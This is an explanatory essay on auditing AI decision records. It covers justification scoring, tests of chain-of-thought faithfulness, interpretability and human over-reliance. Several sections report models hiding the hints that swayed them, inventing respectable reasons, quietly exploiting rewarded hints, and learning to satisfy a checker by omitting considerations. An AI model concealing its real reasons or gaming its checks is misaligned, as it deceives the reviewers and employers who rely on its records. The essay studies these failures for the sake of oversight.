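Suppose the model marks condition 2b of the expense claim as met and adds the note, "The employee explained that the other hotels were full." The format is valid and the quotation behind the note is genuine, but a reviewer can see from the file that the reason doesn't support the finding, because the employee's word isn't the proof the policy requires. The file doesn't show whether the employee's comment led to the finding. Testing that requires experiments on the model, such as checking whether it would mark the same claim as unresolved if the comment were ruder.

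### How DeCert scores a justification

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCert, which scores how well a set of reasons supports a decision. It is designed for language models that compare two replies, A and B, and explain which is better. DeCert treats the reasons as an argument and tests whether the argument is strong enough for the verdict, without using reference reasons. Earlier methods mostly compared a model's reasons with reference reasons from a person or another model, which can be expensive and penalises good reasons that the reference lacks.

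A program first splits the text into single claims. Each claim has a criterion, cited evidence, and links to the claims it builds on. For example, "B converts the units wrongly" supports "B's answer is wrong", which supports "A is better on correctness". DeCert then calculates three scores between 0 and 1.

Soundness measures whether the claims hold up. A verifier model gives each claim j one mark for how well its evidence supports it (gⱼ) and another for how well it follows from the claims beneath it (ℓⱼ). Their product is νⱼ. A conclusion can't be more reliable than its premises, so its final validity is the lowest value in the chain:

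qⱼ = the lowest ν among claim j and all the claims it depends on

For each criterion k, sₖ is the lowest q among its claims, or 1 if the text makes no claims about it. The criteria have weights ωₖ that add up to 1, and

soundness = s₁^ω₁ × s₂^ω₂ × … × sₙ^ωₙ

Since a criterion without claims scores 1, a text could be perfectly sound and omit everything important. Coverage is meant to catch this. Another model reads the request, the two replies and the policy, but not the reasons, and lists up to six issues that ought to affect the choice. Each issue t has an importance ρₜ. DeCert pairs it with the claim that best addresses it, where mₜ is the quality of the match (0, 0.5 or 1) and qₜ is that claim's validity:

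coverage = Σ (ρₜ × mₜ × qₜ) / Σ ρₜ

A claim can count towards only one issue, so a vague sentence such as "A is more accurate" can't cover four errors at once.

Decision support measures whether the verdict follows. For each criterion, the verified claims narrow the comparison to a range from Lₖ to Uₖ, on a scale where 1 means that A is better, −1 that B is better and 0 that they tie. If the text establishes nothing about a criterion, the range stays at −1 to 1. With v = 1 for a verdict of A and v = −1 for B, the result least favourable to the verdict is

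W = v × Σ ωₖ(Lₖ + Uₖ)/2 − Σ ωₖ(Uₖ − Lₖ)/2

and decision support is (1 + W)/2. If W is above zero, every result compatible with the verified claims favours the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so an argument that scores 0 on any one of them scores 0 overall. With an ordinary average, scores of 1, 1 and 0 would come to 0.67.

### When an unstated criterion undermines the verdict

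Suppose a model prefers reply A to reply B under a policy whose criteria are accuracy, clarity and completeness. Its reasons establish that A is plainly more accurate than B and about as clear, but they don't cover completeness.

| Criterion | Weight | Verified range | Worst case for A | Weight × worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
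| Completeness | 0.2 | −1 to 1 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | | −0.06 |

The formula gives the same result. The weighted centres of the ranges add up to 0.30, the weighted half-widths add up to 0.36, and the difference is −0.06. Decision support is 0.47. The reasons don't secure the verdict, because B could still win if it is much more complete.

Now suppose the reasons also establish that the replies tie on completeness. The third range shrinks to 0, and the worst case rises to 0.14, so A now wins even in the worst case. Decision support rises to 0.57. The best guess hasn't changed, since A still leads by 0.30 at the centre of the ranges.

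In the example, completeness below −0.7 is a pivotal condition. Even with accuracy and clarity at their worst for A, the verdict changes only if completeness falls that low, so a reviewer would know to look for something important that B includes and A lacks.

VERDICT fills unresolved gaps in the patient's favour, while DeCert assumes the values least favourable to the verdict. The expense record is closer to DeCert because an unresolved finding blocks approval.

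### What the three scores catch

Sun and colleagues tested the scores by damaging 2,000 judgments in known ways and counting how often each score fell by more than 0.05:

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

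Each score mainly detects the fault it was designed for, which is a good reason to consider all three. The overall score wrongly fell in 20.5 per cent of cases after a harmless edit that added a true but irrelevant detail, and in 16.5 per cent after one that added a real strength of the losing reply.

In one comparison, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Reply A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Reply B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. Two judgments preferred A. One identified the conversion error and scored 0.98. The other called the five-minute answer factually correct, preferred A largely for its presentation, and scored 0.49. The two judgments would have received the same score if only the verdicts had been tested.

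Coverage is the weakest part. GPT-4o-mini, which listed the important issues, found only 29 per cent of those that people had marked in 500 comparisons, and only 32 per cent of the issues it listed matched theirs. The larger GPT-4o found hardly more. People can reasonably divide a problem into issues in different ways, so the true figures may be better, but reasons can evidently score high on coverage while addressing an incomplete list. A record built from a policy avoids much of this problem because the criteria already form the list.

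### Asking a model to check the reasons

The expense record needs only some of these tests. A program computes the decision from the findings, and every criterion has an entry, so the remaining test is whether each note supports its finding. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has a simple prompt for this, which gives a second model one criterion, the verdict on it and the explanation. A positive verdict passes only if the explanation supports every required part of the criterion, and a negative one passes if the explanation identifies at least one part that is missing or contradicted. An explanation too vague to support the verdict fails. The note on the full hotels would fail because it doesn't mention the required proof.

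The wording of such a prompt can strongly affect how well a model judges explanations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models judge explanations of refused requests, each of which had failed for several reasons. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated explanations that would have helped the requester from those that would not (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

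An explanation can name a true obstacle and omit two others, so checking that the stated reasons are correct is not enough. For the expense claim, the employer can test whether the list of reasons is complete without using a model. A program sets the conditions named in the record to "met" and applies the decision rule again. If the claim still doesn't pass, the list is incomplete.

### Four ways to test faithfulness

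None of these checks shows whether the reasons drove the output. Researchers often assume they did. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that about a quarter of recent papers that used a model's written reasoning also treated it as a way to understand the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

Part of the expense record is faithful by design. A rule compares 174 with 170, and another rule combines the findings, so the stated reasons at those points are the real ones. The question is open only for the findings that the model writes, 2b and 4. Testers have four main methods:

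| Test | What the tester does | What suggests an unfaithful reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | Add an irrelevant cue to the input | The cue changes the answer, and the reasons don't mention it |
| Change a stated reason | Alter a fact or thought that should matter | The answer stays the same, or a later explanation omits the change |
| Remove or corrupt the reasoning | Cut it short, insert an error or replace it with dots | The answer stays the same |
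| Look inside the model | Read its internal activity with interpretability methods | The activity doesn't match the stated reason |

VERDICT's developers used the second method when they removed the stated obstacles from patients' records.

#### The 2023 experiments

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the best-known early test, in which Turpin and colleagues gave models reasoning tasks with a biasing hint in the prompt. In some prompts an authority figure favoured one answer, and in others the correct answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention it.

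In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 halfway through its reasoning, it calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67 per cent. On that problem, the written steps affected the answer.

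The reasoning affected the model's answers much more on some problems than on others. It changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra questions, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model didn't seem to be using the extra text for unstated computation. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the model didn't seem to be hiding information in its choice of words either.

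On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96 per cent of the time with or without written reasoning. It didn't need the written steps, but they could still have been an accurate account of how it answered. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks. Judging a one-line comment about hotels is easy for a current model, so the note it writes may have little effect on its finding.

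Writing out reasons can still affect a model's output. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models judging answers were less consistent when told to give only a verdict, without the usual explanation.

### Planted hints in reasoning models

Two reasoning models usually left out the hints that had changed their answers, although models that write long "thinking" texts had seemed likely to do better. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that these hints appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking texts only 25 per cent of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent of the time.

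Young extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 of the hinted runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged the hint, which it did in 69.7 per cent of cases. The rate ran from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relation to size. The type of hint made a large difference:

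| Hint | Switched answers | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data on the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

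The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to first place, added no text that a judge could look for.

An expense system's inputs are more likely to include the first two kinds of influence, such as an earlier decision on a similar claim or a manager's opinion in the comments. Models disclosed these two kinds least.

The exact rates are uncertain. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. It gave a rate of 97.3 per cent for the professor hint instead of 53.9, and ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models instead of seventh. DeepSeek-R1's rate was nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also ran each question only once per condition, so some answers may have switched by chance. The results are better for comparing kinds of hint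 than for predicting how often a given model will omit an influence.

#### The thinking text and the visible answer

A rationale record resembles a model's visible answer more than its thinking text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which the model had given the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
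|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

The open model GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93 per cent of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear in a long text by chance. Even so, a designer who can store the thinking text should keep it for auditors, who can search it for influences that the policy doesn't allow, such as a claimant's job title.

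Asking a model afterwards what drove its output is a poor substitute for testing it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by asking for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, Einstein appeared over 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then inserted a thought into the model's thinking text, either mild (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name) or extreme (avoid Einstein out of hatred for humans). Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared only 8 to 26 per cent of the time after the extreme thought was inserted, so the inserted reasoning clearly drove the answer.

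The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. After an extreme thought, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the real reason in 5.1 per cent of cases, Qwen3-235B in 17.9 and Qwen3-8B in 1.0. The models usually invented a respectable reason instead, such as that the list aimed for a diversity of fields. They disclosed mild thoughts more often, in 35.3, 70.9 and 14.2 per cent of cases respectively. The follow-up question apparently also went to models that had kept the item in their list, so the true disclosure rates are probably a little higher. Even so, an employer who asks a model why it refused a claim two months earlier can expect a plausible answer that may have nothing to do with the refusal.

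#### Judges that return a verdict and a reason

The experiment whose setup most resembles a rationale record used older models. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and return JSON with a choice and a short reason. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", then swapped the labels and asked again.

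Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on explanations of factual questions, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model mentioned the date in its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 57 per cent of its reasons on factual questions, yet its choices still shifted by 32 points, so disclosing an influence doesn't remove it. On creative writing, it mentioned the date in only 5 per cent of its reasons, and its choices shifted by 29 points. Current models may be less affected by dates, but in these tests a valid JSON record with a sensible reason did not prevent the date from influencing the choice.

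*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) turns this kind of test into a standard. A judge passes if irrelevant cues change neither its verdict nor measurable features of its explanation. This is easier to test than full faithfulness because it doesn't require knowing the model's real reasons, but it covers only the cues the testers try.

### Do hint tests measure faithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because a model's computation involves far more than a few sentences can hold. In their main experiments, on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80 per cent of the explanations counted as unfaithful under the hint test. They also erased single reasoning steps from the model's parameters and checked whether its answer changed. For some models, more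 than half of the explanations that failed the hint test contained a step whose erasure changed the answer. They report that the findings also hold for larger models and for reasoning models.

They also sampled many explanations for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. For hints in hidden data or visual marks, sampling more explanations barely raised the chance that one would mention the hint.

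The objection is right about definitions, but a reviewer normally sees only one record and can't see an influence it leaves out, whatever researchers call the omission. The distinction matters more to a designer trying to fix the problem. A longer note or a field for other factors should reduce omissions caused by lack of space, but if the model's account is wrong, a longer note will contain more wrong sentences. Testing the model with a few planted hints, with and without the extra field, would show which is the case.

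*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem, which affects tests that edit the input. Models can react to changes as small as a missing comma, so an answer may change for reasons unrelated to the fact the tester altered. An unnatural edit can also trigger a refusal. If a tester deletes the evidence, a model may fill the gap from general knowledge and give the same answer. A fair test therefore needs several runs for each version and a control, such as rewording the comment without changing its content or tone.

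### Looking inside the model

Interpretability methods could in principle show whether the stated reasons drove the output by revealing what the model used, and some results are suggestive. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint affected the answer partly by changing the written reasoning, even when the text never mentioned the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write mostly about the evidence for one option, which then leads to the answer. Hao and colleagues found that patterns of internal activity associated with flattery and deception were strong while models invented their explanations. Such a pattern may be a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't identify the true reason for the output.

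*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of these tools, and its results are discouraging. It introduces CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had evidently caused the error, even though they have no effect on the calculation.

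The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that turn a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one tool, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

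The same kinds of tools have worked on models that researchers had trained to hide a secret or a quirk. In those models, the tools often reveal the secret by finding a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. The cause of an ordinary influence is in the conversation among many other details, and the hard part is knowing which one mattered. For now, an employer who doubts a note on 2b will learn more by editing the claim and running it again than by using these tools. CHIVE's full investigations cost about 1 to 2 dollars each. Interpretability would be more valuable where no clean edit exists, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

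### Whether an unfaithful record is still useful

A record can help a reviewer even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. For example, the reviewer can check a claim that a booking site showed no room under 170 euros by opening the screenshot. This check doesn't depend on what happened inside the model, and neither do checks on quotations and sources. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument that people can assess. A model might set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, for instance, and leave the decision to the doctor.

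METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related case for the thinking text in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It considers complete faithfulness a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. In its view, the text needs to contain enough information to catch problems in practice, and METR's experiments suggested that it might.

Every claim in an explanation can be true even when the explanation omits something that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances but a different sentence about religion. It rejected one, saying the debts were too high for the income,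 and approved the other, saying good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision differed between the two versions, it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of responses.

In hiring, several models favoured women, or candidates with names associated with Black Americans, by roughly 3 to 5 points. These effects, found in 2025 models, are small, and about a third of the effects the study detected had confidence intervals that included zero. But a 3.7-point gap would change thousands of decisions for a lender with 100,000 applicants, and a reviewer who checked the figures in every record would find nothing wrong.

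I think both sides are right about different parts of a record.

 

A hidden influence can affect an output only where the criterion leaves room for judgment. Politeness can't change 174 euros to 170, but it can affect whether a screenshot counts as sufficient proof, or whether debts are "too high" when no policy sets a limit. The more precise the criterion, the more a reviewer can rely on checking the record's claims.

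What the reader does with the reason also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If a note asks for a screenshot and an employee spends an evening finding one, the screenshot needs to affect the output.

#### A paired test for the expense claim

An employer can look for hidden influences by comparing many cases. Suppose it runs 400 past claims through the AI twice, once with a polite comment and once with a curt one that states the same facts. In 18 claims, finding 2b is "met" only with the polite comment, and in 4 it is "met" only with the curt one. The polite wording therefore raised the share of "met" findings by 14 in 400, or 3.5 percentage points.

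Randomness also changes some findings, but about equally in both directions. Randomness alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 in about 0.4 per cent of such tests. The employer can then read the 22 pairs of notes to see whether any mention tone.

Testing many cues makes false alarms more likely. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the usual threshold of 5 per cent by the number of cues. With 20 cues, the threshold would be 0.25 per cent, and the result on politeness would no longer meet it. The employer would need more claims to confirm that result.

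### Training a model to satisfy the checker

Once a checker exists, a developer can train the model to score well on it. This can improve the reasons, or just teach the model what the checker accepts. Suppose a checker lowers the score of every note that mentions the employee's tone. The model's score rises by the same amount whether it stops considering tone or still considers it but leaves it out of the note.

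DeCert is an encouraging case. Sun and colleagues used its scores to train two small judges, from the Llama and Qwen families. For each comparison they collected eight judgments. Where some verdicts were wrong, the training favoured a correct one, and where all were right, it favoured the one with the better reasons. They compared the results with training on verdicts alone:

| Judge and test | Verdicts alone | With DeCert |
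|---|---|---|
| Llama, RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen, RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Llama, JudgeBench | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The JudgeBench figures count a verdict only if it stays right when the two replies swap places.

The reasons also improved on measures outside the training score. When the researchers edited a reply to change an important point, the trained Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9 per cent of cases, compared with 64.5 per cent before training. The judge therefore seems to have learned more than how to raise its training score. But Sun and colleagues state that they haven't shown the reasons to be faithful. The overall score also failed to detect about a third of the judgments that had key issues removed, so heavier training might teach a model that it can omit awkward points.

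Training models to give faithful explanations has had mixed results. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes using edited inputs as a training signal to teach a model to disclose the factors that changed its output. However, the model may learn only the kind of edit used in training. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Zaman and Srivastava likewise warn that rewarding models for mentioning hints could produce explanations that mention hints without describing the reasoning any better.

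Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE's results. Some were trained to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They improved considerably, even on kinds of conversation absent from the training data. A different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that the models' answers relied on information about themselves that other models lacked. Models trained to write open-ended explanations did worse. Their explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

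Rewarding only the final answer doesn't solve the problem either. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

A developer who trains a model against a checker should therefore hold out some tests, with cues the model hasn't seen in training, and rerun them after each round of training. If the share of notes that pass the checker rises from 80 to 95 per cent while politeness still shifts finding 2b by 3.5 points, the training has made the notes more convincing without making the findings fairer.

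## How human reviewers use the record

If the model had wrongly marked both unresolved findings in the expense claim as met, the decision rule would have approved the claim. Reviewers are supposed to catch such errors. A clear record might make the error easier to notice, or it might make the approval look so well documented that nobody checks it.

Doctors screened patients faster with TrialGPT, and a clinician preferred some of VERDICT's explanations even when its decisions were wrong. Neither result shows whether a record helps people catch errors. An experiment to test this has to include wrong outputs and measure over-reliance, which is how often people accept them. It also has to measure how often people reject correct outputs, because reviewers could avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything.

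### Experiments with members of the public

Researchers ran such experiments before today's language models. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was right. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance if they made checking the answer much easier than solving the task. Three experiments from 2026 support one or the other of these findings, depending on the task.

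In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or say that more research was needed. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window.

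The explanations made no clear difference to over-reliance. When a verdict was wrong, people used it 39 per cent of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32 per cent with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36 per cent with neither, and these differences could be due to chance. But the explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group without one, 83 per cent did, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the other two groups. Many people seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for some of the evidence. Because all three groups could open the evidence, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

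*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Its 320 participants read a table of facts about a student or an adult, and predicted whether the student had passed a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was similar in every group. People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

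Explanations helped most in a test that Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave each of 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied an answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its ten answers were right.

| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
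|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 60 per cent, and only the group with the model's explanations did better. Even that group corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers. With 20 people per group, the exact figures are uncertain, but that group's advantage over each of the others is unlikely to be due to chance.

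The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the answer but rose after the explanation.

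### Experiments with professionals

Professionals over-rely on AI too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, so these results can't be applied directly to everyday work.

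In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis.

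Part of this gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it gave its reasons, 75 per cent when it gave one diagnosis, and 65 per cent when it gave a list (counting only the first entry). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the three kinds of advice were all correct or all wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. It kept its advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right.

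When the first entry in the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for a wrong diagnosis in the other two formats. The size of this gap is doubtful because only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format had a wrong diagnosis, and these were not all the same cases across formats.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a reviewer's use of a rationale record. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

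Physicians were much more likely to give up their own answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's. When the AI was right and the physician was wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9 per cent of cases if they thought a citation supported it and in 34.0 per cent if they thought none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's answer and in 23 of 25 where they thought none did.

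These last numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. The physicians may also have corrected some mistakes just because they looked at the question again. But they all had to judge every passage before giving a final answer, and most reviewers of expense claims would not be that careful. A passage about the right disease can seem to prove an answer when it doesn't, and the employee's comment about full hotels can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

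### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from whether the reader can check the explanation against something. The text of an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the step where an explanation goes wrong. A table of facts about a student doesn't determine whether the student passed, so an explanation that cites few absences and regular study sounds sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong. Most findings in an expense record resemble the LSAT questions, because the policy and the documents determine whether they are correct.

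People also defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This fits what Vasconcelos and colleagues found, and may be why explanations didn't help with the visual puzzles. Comparing a verbal description with nine small panels could easily take as long as solving the puzzle.

People also read more evidence when it is on the same screen. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. In earlier studies they cite, people clicked on links to sources only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap, but putting evidence on the same screen is an easy improvement.

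Expertise reduces automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, but doesn't eliminate it. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more training protected against automation bias. Experts can recognise a wrong answer from their own knowledge. An accounts clerk knows the travel policy but not which hotels in a distant town had rooms that night, so the clerk can only judge condition 2b as a novice would.

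Explanations don't reliably undo the harm of bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

### What code reviewers ask for

Software developers have recently had to review large amounts of AI-written work, so their preferences are informative. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 of them in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Most had reviewed at least ten that were mainly AI-written. They answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes:

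| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Wants a summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Wants someone to state that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

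Reviewers also said they would spend less time reading the description of an AI-written change and more time running the code. Several mentioned AI-generated tests and explanations that also needed checking. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

For a rationale record, this suggests keeping notes short and making the original documents easy to open. It also suggests naming someone who can answer reviewers' questions about the policy, such as whether laundry counts as a personal purchase. But Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what they want and do, and didn't test whether any of it helps them find faults. Participants in the visual puzzle experiment became more confident after explanations that didn't improve their answers.

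### Arranging the screen

Designers often recommend four layouts: showing the evidence before the verdict, listing unresolved items first, presenting evidence on both sides, and asking for the reviewer's own judgment before showing the system's. Experiments support some of these more than others.

#### Evidence before the verdict

Showing the evidence before the verdict has only indirect support, because none of these experiments compared the two orders. People who had an explanation opened less evidence, so putting the quotation above the note might lead more of them to read it. Showing the evidence on the same screen instead of behind a link has better support.

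The screen should also show the record's label for each passage, such as "inconclusive" for the employee's comment, because apparent support made physicians give up right answers. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that show whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject. But if the model supplies the label, it can be wrong, and a wrong "supports" label might do more harm than no label.

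#### Unresolved items first

This order saves the reviewer from searching for the open questions, and it suits the code reviewers' reluctance to approve anything uncertain. No experiment here tested it. Reviewers may deal with the unresolved items and approve the rest without checking it, including a finding that the model has wrongly marked as met. A sensible precaution, also untested, is to have the reviewer check the evidence for one settled finding chosen at random.

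Confidence percentages need more caution than codes. Participants in the fact-checking experiment used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 per cent of those with low certainty. By design, high certainty was equally common among right and wrong verdicts, so the figures influenced participants without helping them tell which verdicts were right. This is another reason to show only confidence figures that have been checked against results.

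#### Evidence for and against

The results are mixed. In the fact-checking experiment, the group given explanations of uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed and conflicted, had the lowest rate of over-reliance. The margin wasn't significant, though, and some participants found the explanations contradictory and confusing. The radiologists' list of five diagnoses used a different format, justifying each option without giving the evidence against it, but it shows that offering alternatives doesn't necessarily make people more critical.

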